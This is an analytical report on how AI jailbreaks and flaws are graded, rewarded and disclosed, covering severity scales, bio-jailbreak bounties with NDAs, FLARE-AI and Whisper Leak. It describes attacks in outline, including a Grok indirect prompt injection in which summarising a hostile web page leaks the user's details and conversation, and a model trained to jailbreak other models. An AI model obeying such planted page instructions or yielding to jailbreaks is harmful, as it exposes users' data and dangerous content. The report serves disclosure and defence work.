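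Resilient Cyber also objects that the criteria ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's production systems. This matters most to organisations that deploy models, and less in the kind of case that led to the scale, where the user wants help attacking someone else and uses the output elsewhere. A deploying organisation would need to add its own assessment of what its agent can reach, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't bother.

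The scale covers only cyber misuse, so Pliny's claims about chemistry and explosives would have no CJS level, however good the evidence for them. Anthropic's unpaid reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks has the same limit, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Extending the scale to biology would take more than changing the examples, because a scorer can run eight models on the same piece of code and compare the results, but nobody can safely test whether instructions for a pathogen work.

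0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks differently from Anthropic. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates them from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the outputs are. Its tests include weapons content about anthrax. A jailbreak that works on every company's model scores higher on 0DIN's scale but can score lower on Anthropic's, because the availability of the same output elsewhere reduces the capability gain. 0DIN's approach suits someone deciding which techniques the industry should fix first, while Anthropic's suits a decision about one model.

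### CNAS's proposals for handling incidents

CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS wants the US government to have a standing process for handling jailbreaks, and makes four recommendations.

1. CAISI and the National Security Agency should meet model developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.
2. The two agencies should take in reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants and test them on other companies' models. They would also share the results within government and authorise public disclosure.
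3. They should grade each jailbreak on universality (how many requests and subjects it works on), depth (whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent task), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it).
4. The government should match its response to the grade. Options range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access, and the government can also help likely targets to strengthen their defences.

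The argument for monthly meetings is that the balance between attack and defence has shifted quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for one of its defences in more than 1,700 hours. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated way to refine attacks on models whose internals the attacker can't see, and in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. An official who knew only the January result would have badly misjudged the risk by the summer.

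The second recommendation would have helped most in June. Government testers could have checked whether other models produced the same output, instead of choosing between Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply. But testing takes time, and CNAS does not say what should happen to public access in the meantime. One of its suggested responses, limiting access to users with a verified identity, might have allowed Anthropic to comply with the order without cutting off every user.

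Giving the agencies power to authorise disclosure is harder to defend. CNAS wants them to reduce the security risk of publication, which is a good reason to delay releasing a working jailbreak prompt. But an agency could also withhold the fact that a serious jailbreak exists, which an application developer may need to know to prepare for losing access to a model. CNAS does not specify the limits of this power.

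Anthropic has offered the government some of what CNAS wants. In its post of 30 June, it promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks immediately. It did not make a similar promise to notify the companies that build products on its models.

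### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Its four criteria closely match Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
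|---|---|---|---|
| How much more can an attacker do? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easy is it to obtain? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth | No separate criterion |

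According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each of the Forum's criteria has a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two "ease" criteria measure likelihood. The combined result runs from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards. A 3 for scope means the technique works across at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign.

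The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their usual policies. This is useful because a company could otherwise treat a 0 as permission to close the report. The baseline still moves as models improve, and the framework still covers only cyber misuse. OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners in June, is now involved, but model developers still control the framework.

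The Forum is taking comments on the rating system until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

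## Confidential bounties and publication before a fix

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that extract information about biological weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to reveal what they find, so the public may never hear about a flaw. Other researchers, after the vendor stopped answering them, have published flaws that still worked. Attackers can then learn about a flaw before the vendor has done anything about it.

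### What the bounties pay and forbid

OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got its model to answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI (2026) has since turned its short competitions into a permanent private programme, limited to biology, and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. In the spring 2026 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied the NDA to all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

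Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers guarding against biological weapons content. It gives accepted applicants free access to a test copy of its latest model and a set of harmful questions to try. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any details of the classifiers and models. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

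A participant who finds a working jailbreak may earn nothing and still be unable to talk about it. OpenAI's spring round promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, and Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that it considers new and sufficiently harmful under an internal rubric.

In July 2026, Anthropic launched a programme to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, together with its draft severity scale. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers in August, describe the programme's terms as much more open than usual.

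| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| What a finder may publish | In the spring 2026 round, no prompts, outputs or findings | Only the programme's existence and their own participation, unless Anthropic agrees to more | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
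| Telling other affected vendors | Unclear | Apparently only with consent | Allowed |

### The criticism of the agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both looked for universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They know the process well, though they would benefit from more freedom to publish.

Critics mainly object that the bounty NDAs can cover a jailbreak indefinitely, whereas an ordinary embargo ends after a few months. It is also unclear whether a participant may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's published terms make no exception for governments, so a participant who found something alarming would apparently need consent to call officials the way Amazon did over Fable 5.

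Researchers who refuse to sign have few alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. This is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. Its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem.

Developers that provide an address for reports don't always reply to them, though. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok chatbot. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback forms, which let them flag a bad response but not describe the method that produced it.

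They suggest that vendors may ignore such reports partly because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is a guess about motives, and an outsider would see much the same behavior from a vendor with an understaffed safety team.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the NDAs but narrowing them. An NDA should still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. Researchers should also be allowed to inform governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish their grading rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert, and eventually they want a third-party clearinghouse to handle the reports. They also ask for year-round bounties, which OpenAI and Anthropic now have for biology.

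### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for the vendors is that publishing a working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, because attackers could use the jailbreak to collect information from the model before the vendor blocked it. Nobody can take that information back. A published prompt also helps people who could never have found one themselves.

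A jailbreak prompt can remain dangerous after a fix, because it may still work with small changes or on a competitor's model. So it is reasonable to keep the prompt secret even after the jailbreak is "resolved". It is also reasonable to keep Anthropic's question set secret. If a participant leaked it, future tests would be less informative, and attackers would learn which biological information the company is most worried about.

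These reasons don't justify keeping everything else secret. If a researcher could say only that she had found a universal jailbreak in May and that the vendor took six weeks to block it, she would help governments and corporate customers judge how quickly the vendor responds without helping anyone make a weapon. The announcement might encourage attackers to look for another jailbreak, but they already have good reason to look. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

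The narrower agreement therefore seems better than the current ones. Its main difficulty is deciding what counts as a general description, because the name of a technique may be all that a skilled attacker needs. A vendor could ask to review the text before publication, as long as any objection had to include a reason and arrive by a fixed date.

Ordinary users lose little directly from these NDAs, since a warning wouldn't protect them from a stranger's jailbreak. Officials and other model developers lose more, because they could act on the information.

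### Why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure. The government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports.

If a jailbroken model finds a vulnerability in a program, the program's maker can often patch it, but there is no comparable patch for people's susceptibility to a disease. This difference could justify stricter rules about biological prompts and outputs. It doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to warn a second vendor that its model has the same weakness, and that warning is, if anything, more urgent for biology.

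Anthropic's rules for ordinary vulnerabilities also favour publication more. When it finds a serious flaw in someone else's software, it aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days, or 45 for less serious flaws. A patch can change the date, and Anthropic makes exceptions for compelling security reasons. In its own security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to restrict reports to other organisations. But it asks those researchers to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else that a flaw exists, and sets no deadline for giving it. So a researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic is less certain of when she can publish than Anthropic is when it reports one to another company.

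### Two publications before a fix

In summer 2026, Adversa AI published a flaw in Grok and Mindgard published one in Cursor, the AI code editor, after each security company gave up waiting for the vendor to fix it.

| | Grok | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could do | Obtain a user's personal details and the prompts from their conversation | Run a program on a developer's Windows computer |
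| Reported to the vendor | 3 June 2026 | 15 December 2025 |
| Published | 20 August 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Time between the two | 78 days | 211 days |
| Last confirmed by the finder | 19 August 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Does a prompt play a part? | Yes, through indirect prompt injection | No |

The Grok attack worked when someone asked the chatbot to summarise a hostile web page. It could send the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in that conversation. The user saw no warning in the company's demonstration. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the June report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Ars Technica (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when the site published its story.

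xAI had been in a similar dispute before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who spent weeks in late 2024 answering the company's questions about similar flaws. xAI closed all his reports as "Informational", and he then published them to warn users.

Adversa AI used a related technique to jailbreak Gemini but did not tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had changed a filter or the model itself. Adversa AI could still have sent Google an unpaid report, but excluding a type of flaw from a disclosure programme makes a vendor more likely to first hear about an example from the news.

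The Cursor flaw is an ordinary software bug in an AI product. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) confirms that the attack involves no prompt injection and no language model. Opening a hostile project on Windows was enough to run the attacker's program with the developer's access to source code and cloud accounts. Unlike prompt injection, this kind of bug can be fixed completely, so the seven-month wait is harder to excuse.

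According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Cursor's security chief blamed an automation failure for the lack of a reply to Mindgard's first message and invited Mindgard to resubmit the report through a private bounty programme. The programme closed it as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, staff at the bounty platform HackerOne reproduced the problem and passed it to Cursor, but Mindgard's later requests for updates went unanswered.

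After publication, Cursor responded publicly and pointed to Workspace Trust, a feature that limits what an unfamiliar project can do. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by 28 July Cursor had patched the flaw, which now had a CVE number. Two weeks of publicity may well have prompted the fix after seven months of private messages had failed to. But the newest version Mindgard had tested was from April, and Cursor had released others since, so the dates alone don't show when Cursor started work on the fix.

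*Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, within three days, Cursor fixed a different flaw that let a project run commands before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. Cursor then closed the bug report as "informative", even though it had led to a fix. A researcher who saw only that label might have concluded that Cursor was ignoring the problem and published too early.

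Adversa AI and Mindgard both sell AI security products, and Adversa AI's post recommends its own platform as a defence. Both companies benefit from publicity, so they had a commercial interest in publishing. That is little reason to doubt the dates they give, because the vendors of the affected products could easily have disputed them.

### When to publish

Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability's details whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that users have a right to protect themselves. Supporters of an embargo reply that most attackers don't know about the flaw and would all learn of it at once if it were published. Which side is right depends largely on what users could do with the warning.

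Cursor users could avoid the flaw by following Mindgard's advice to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment, isolated from the rest of the computer. Mindgard also told companies how to block the attack on machines they manage. Grok users could stop asking it to read unfamiliar pages, or keep private matters out of those conversations. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) relayed a warning to ordinary users five days after Adversa AI's publication.

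But most users won't see such a warning. Suppose a fifth of users see it and avoid the flaw. If publication also increases attacks on the rest by more than 25%, the total number of victims goes up. So even for an avoidable flaw, the warning alone may not justify publishing early.

Publication's effect on the vendor can matter much more. Suppose attackers are already reaching 100 users a week, and the vendor would take another 26 weeks to fix the flaw if nobody published it, leaving 2,600 victims. If publication gets the flaw fixed in two weeks, it does more harm than silence only if attackers reach more than 1,300 users a week during that time. But if no attacker knew about the flaw beforehand, every victim in those two weeks is a result of the publication. Finders rarely know whether attackers already know about a flaw, though someone else is more likely to have found it if it is simple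 and in a popular product.

The case for an embargo on the details is stronger when users can't avoid a flaw, as with EchoLeak. A customer who wanted to switch Copilot off would have needed only a notice that a serious flaw existed, not an explanation of the method, though even that notice would have told attackers where to look.

An embargo like this depends on the vendor working on a fix. If the vendor stops replying, users remain exposed and the finder is protecting only the vendor's reputation. Agreeing on a deadline at the start helps, because the vendor then knows that not replying won't delay publication.

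An embargo on a prompt injection needs an end date that doesn't depend on a complete fix. xAI can block the route that Adversa AI found, but Grok will still process web pages and private conversations together, and someone will probably find another route. Adversa AI waited 78 days, well over CERT/CC's default of 45. That wait seems long enough for a flaw that was exposing private conversations.

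Weapons jailbreaks also have no complete fix, but the balance of harms is different because users can't avoid them and a published prompt may help attackers for as long as variants of it work. It still makes sense to set a fixed date for disclosing that a jailbreak exists and how the vendor responded, but the prompt itself may have to stay secret for years.

### Publishing the finding without the prompt

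Researchers can decide separately when to publish and how much to reveal. Adversa AI published its finding and advice for defenders but withheld the working attack text, so nobody can simply copy the attack. It did explain the mechanism at length, which gives a skilled attacker a good starting point.

This compromise works less well for the Cursor flaw. The bug was so simple that administrators couldn't block it without learning roughly how it worked. Mindgard could have just told people to avoid unfamiliar projects, but companies would then have had to rely on every developer to follow that advice. The advice for Grok users, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about the attack.

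In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), one language model tried to jailbreak three others over conversations of up to ten rounds. (The paper is unrelated to the company Adversa AI.) Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. According to its disclosure statement, the paper reports the results for each model but withholds the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. Other researchers can ask the author for this material.

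Withholding the prompts makes the result hard for readers to check. The study has only one conversation for each combination of model and task, so a reader without the prompts can't tell whether a success was a fluke. Sharing the prompts on request partly solves this, but one person then has to judge who is a genuine researcher.

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three vendors before publication, on the grounds that the successful approaches were already well known and revealed no new technical vulnerability. That is a reasonable argument against an embargo, but a weaker one against sending the vendors the prompts. A company may know about a general approach without knowing that a particular version of it still makes its current model comply fully on the first attempt. Sending the prompts privately would have given the vendors something to test without increasing the risk to the public.

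The paper also announces the release of the attacking model, which generates prompts of the kind the paper withholds. The author defends the release as infrastructure for defensive testing, and the model has clear faults, including drifting from its task in long conversations. But anyone with enough computing power could use it to look for new jailbreaks, so withholding four successful prompts that it wrote offers less protection.

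## FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A prompt attack often works on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. Suppose a researcher finds an injection that makes email assistants from three companies forward private messages. To report it to all three, she has to find the right address at each company, check whether the company accepts reports of this kind of flaw, and rewrite her description of the attack to fit each form.

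FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source website where someone who finds a flaw can write one report and choose who receives it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They also think many jailbreaks end up on social media partly because the right inbox is hard to find.

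### The 2025 proposal

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that AI developers need independent outsiders to report flaws. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three demands:

1. Finders should use a standard report that names the system, the policy violated and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also give a measure of how often the bad output appears.
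2. Developers should promise a safe harbour and open a reporting programme that covers safety as well as security. It should let finders report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer works on the flaw.
3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, including application developers and government agencies. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

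A measure of how often an attack works would make triage easier, because an analyst who knows that the attack rarely works will keep trying to reproduce it after a few failures.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the Center, the most ambitious of these ideas, as "a sort of public clearinghouse" of known flaws and of developers' efforts to address them. The article also mentions a plan for a prototype website for submitting standard reports. FLARE-AI provides that website and does some of the report routing proposed for the Center. But it doesn't set publication dates or keep a public list of flaws, and only the developers can grant a safe harbour.

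### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The FLARE-AI team compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and groups that collect AI failures. Three accept anonymous reports, nine have a way to make reports public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs on Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, has 53. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients told the team they need this information to decide what to deal with first.

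These systems also do different jobs. The AI Incident Database collects news reports about AI harms. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the database's total at 1,140 incidents. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts reports of flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. Both are useful to people who study how AI systems fail. But neither database can fix a flaw in a mail assistant, and the vendor may not learn of the flaw if a researcher reports it only to a database.

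The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The people who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), a MITRE representative said the organisation had deliberately limited the required fields on its form so that more people would share incidents. When Longpre and colleagues looked at the form in July 2025, it required only 15 of 53 fields, though of the other 11 systems only CISA's requires more.

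Academics were the largest group among the 49, with 14 people, followed by AI developers with nine. The list includes no hospitals, law firms or similar organisations that use AI products, and no ordinary users. This may be why the design does much more to get reports to vendors than to warn the people exposed.

### Six forms or one

Suppose the researcher wants to report one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The counts in the table come from Longpre and colleagues.

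| Recipient | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty form) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| All six | 52–53 | 121–140 | |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

She would have to complete 52 or 53 fields on the six separate forms, compared with 6 on FLARE-AI (an appendix to the paper gives 6 to 8). But the CERT/CC and MITRE ATLAS forms account for 28 of the 52 or 53, and if she wanted to tell only the three vendors, she would have 17 or 18 fields to complete.

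The number of fields is also a rough measure of work, because a company name counts the same as a page of instructions for reproducing an attack, and she could copy much of her text from one form to the next. The forms may have changed too. The team looked at them between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

A more serious problem is that a report with only six fields may be too thin to use. If it omits the model version or how the researcher accessed the model, the developer has to write back and ask, and the researcher loses some of the time she saved. FLARE-AI has optional fields for these details, but a researcher in a hurry will skip them. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early prototypes on flaws the researchers had already found, and used their comments to improve the form. They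 leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage.

### Filling in a report

Filing a FLARE-AI report takes eight steps. In the first, the reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter can't continue and gets directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

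The other two answers determine whether the reporter is filing a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The researcher reporting the mail injection has tested it only on her own accounts, so she answers no to the first question and yes to the second. She is therefore filing a vulnerability report and will see the questions about how an attacker could use the flaw.

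In step 2 she chooses the affected systems and can give her contact details. If she doesn't know which model an assistant runs on, she can select "unknown". In the next steps she classifies the impact, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and attaches evidence. She also gives separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Academics had asked for this because a fault such as flattery may do little harm in one conversation but real harm across millions.

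She can also record her plans for publication. In step 8 she downloads the report and chooses its recipients from a list. The site has already ticked the ones that match her answers.

The download is in JSON, a text format that programs can read, or JSON-LD, which also links terms to shared definitions. A vendor's software could then sort incoming reports by product without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into a particular recipient's format, such as CERT/CC's.

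The sorting depends on reporters answering accurately. The paper's sample report is marked as having caused real-world harm, but it describes someone's own test of an attack that copied part of an OpenAI model's weights. A recipient who sorted reports by that answer would put this one among the incidents, ahead of untested flaws that might be more urgent.

### From a report to a public note

The route through CERT/CC is the one most likely to end in a public warning. CERT/CC handles cases that involve several vendors in a system called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report sent there from FLARE-AI goes through these stages:

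1. The report enters VINCE.
2. Experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review it.
3. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products.
4. They can assign CVE numbers and publish vulnerability notes for the vendors and users affected.

The third stage could be especially useful for prompt attacks. The researcher tested three mail assistants, but dozens of smaller companies may sell assistants built on the same models, and she has no list of them. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI team and works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, points out that a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't looking at all the vendors that might have the same problem.

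CERT/CC also gives the vendors a default deadline of 45 days, whereas FLARE-AI sets none. The route suits injections better than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may not meet the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability.

El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news report, says FLARE-AI's creators compare it to Downdetector, a website where people can see whether a service is having problems. The comparison is misleading for users because FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports. A customer who wonders whether her mail assistant has a known flaw can't look it up there, and will learn of it only if one of the recipients publishes something about it.

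At launch, a reporter could complete the form, download the report and see a list of suggested recipients, but the site sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The university describes VINCE as one of the connected routes, although McIlvenny said the checks across vendors were still to come. There seems to be no later public account of who else receives reports directly. A finder with an urgent flaw should therefore download the report and send it to each vendor herself. The site's directory of 15 reporting systems would help her find where to send it.

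### Whisper Leak and its 28 notifications

A finder who reaches every vendor may still get very different responses. One example is Whisper Leak, a flaw that two Microsoft researchers reported to many companies in 2025. The attacker only watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot and sends nothing to the model, so it is not a prompt attack. Chatbots usually send their replies in small pieces, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece.

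In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to tell from these patterns whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. An internet provider or a government could use the same method to find people who discuss a forbidden political topic.

McDonald and Bar Or report that they notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to contact them. The researchers published in November.

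If the figure of 28 providers is right, the paper names only one in seven as having acted. But the researchers tested 28 *models* from 11 hosting companies, so 28 may be the number of models, not providers. Four out of 11 would be a much better record, though still a minority.

The flaw can't have completely surprised providers. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's post about the attack, cites 2024 research that inferred the length of individual words or word pieces from encrypted replies. Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding random padding to its replies, so other providers had a public example of a partial defence more than a year before McDonald and Bar Or wrote to them.

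Microsoft's public account was more positive than the paper. According to Madhyamam's *Microsoft uncovers Whisper Leak flaw*, the company reported "successful collaboration" with the affected vendors, whereas McDonald and Bar Or call the responses "mixed". The paper does not name the providers that refused to fix the flaw or did not reply. In November 2025, a Claude or Gemini user could learn from the paper how well the attack had worked on particular models, but not whether Anthropic or Google had refused to fix it, had not replied or was still working on it.

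xAI's record is uneven even within one company. It fixed Whisper Leak within about two months, but Barton-Cooper and Adversa AI had no such success with their reports about Grok. The flaws were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, Microsoft's security response team helped to send the Whisper Leak notices, and a message from Microsoft may get more attention than one from a lone researcher. If so, a report that arrives through CERT/CC might also do better than one that a stranger sends from a website.

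### Two other designs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whose AI Frontiers article criticised the bounty agreements, want AI to have a disclosure system like the one developed in cybersecurity decades ago, with a third-party clearinghouse to handle reports. With FLARE-AI, the reporter has to choose the recipients and follow up with them. A clearinghouse could take over that work, and its staff could recognise when several people had reported the same jailbreak.

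A clearinghouse that keeps its reports would hold working jailbreaks, including some for weapons information, so it would need much better security than a website that stores nothing. It would also need the developers' cooperation, since a researcher who has signed a bounty's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to submit reports to it. CNAS (2026) proposes giving a similar job to US government agencies.

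The other design, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is for organisations that have had something go wrong. The Linux Foundation published a draft in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), an organisation could confidentially share details of security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, would analyse them, notify the parties affected and look for safeguards that keep failing across its members.

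Near misses are a useful addition. Suppose an attack makes a bank's assistant try to send customer records to a stranger, and a spending or permission limit stops it. Nobody has suffered a loss and the press may have nothing to report, but other banks would like to know which attack got that far. Confidentiality makes the bank more likely to share this, but it also means that the bank's customers won't learn of it from SAFE.

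Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the alliance had more than 120 members a week after its launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Their absence might not matter much for a flaw in an open-source agent, but many organisations' assistants run on their models. The FLARE-AI team consulted all three companies, so FLARE-AI may have a better chance of reaching them, although being consulted doesn't commit a company to act on reports.

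### Leaks during an embargo

Each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, sending it to 12 recipients instead of one raises the risk from 2% to about 22%. Longpre and colleagues accept that wider distribution could help attackers. They rely partly on the reporter's control over who receives the report and on FLARE-AI's lack of a central store.

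Telling fewer vendors is also risky, because if the researcher tells only one of the three mail companies, users of the other two assistants remain exposed. The sensible compromise is to send the working attack to the affected vendors and one coordinator, and to notify the public databases later.

The list of recipients ticked in FLARE-AI could work against this, because it may include incident databases. Longpre and colleagues describe a system in which developers receive the full technical details while these databases receive only public information. That would remove most of the danger, as long as the reporter hasn't explained the attack in a part of the report that is shared with the databases.

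Many reports don't need an embargo. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from flaws in a model's behaviour in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. An attacker gains little, however, from knowing that a chatbot tends to flatter its users. FLARE-AI accepts reports of both kinds of flaw, so a similar rule would help reporters decide whom to tell first.

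### Too many reports

An easier form may also bring in more reports than anyone can read. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence PBC, says in an article carried by traeai that FLARE-AI could be useful, but warns of a flood of reports, many of them not serious.

Ordinary software companies already have this problem. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could submit after low-quality, AI-generated ones clogged its reviews. An Italian company that had reached the limit then found a serious flaw in Apple's Mac software and couldn't report it. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

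FLARE-AI could make this worse, because 100 poor reports that each go to 12 recipients become 1,200 items to review. Reports of prompt attacks are also unusually easy to duplicate. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that people might send many reports that differ only slightly in the prompt or the output, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. But FLARE-AI keeps no reports, so it can't compare new ones with earlier ones, and each recipient would have to make the comparison. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could do this once for everyone, if it had enough staff.

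The standard format should help recipients sort reports, which could outweigh the extra volume for a vendor that now receives long, unstructured emails. Small vendors will benefit less. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations can more easily connect their systems to machine-readable reports.

Anonymous reporting may be the hardest feature to keep. HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identity in the third quarter of 2026 as part of its response to the rising volume of reports. The requirement deters spam, but it also excludes an employee who wants to report a flaw in her employer's assistant without risking her job.

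### No duty to act

None of these designs requires a vendor to fix anything. The Whisper Leak researchers reported to providers separately, which is the work FLARE-AI is meant to save, and some providers still refused to act or ignored them. A shared system could make it easier to see which vendors haven't responded if a coordinator recorded when each one received a report and later published the dates. FLARE-AI can't do this alone because it doesn't keep reports.

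Government backing might give the reports more weight. In June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill under which the standards institute NIST would develop common definitions and reporting standards and support a national database of AI flaws (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). This would partly address Chowdhury's other concern, that reporting schemes need credible and authoritative organisations behind them.

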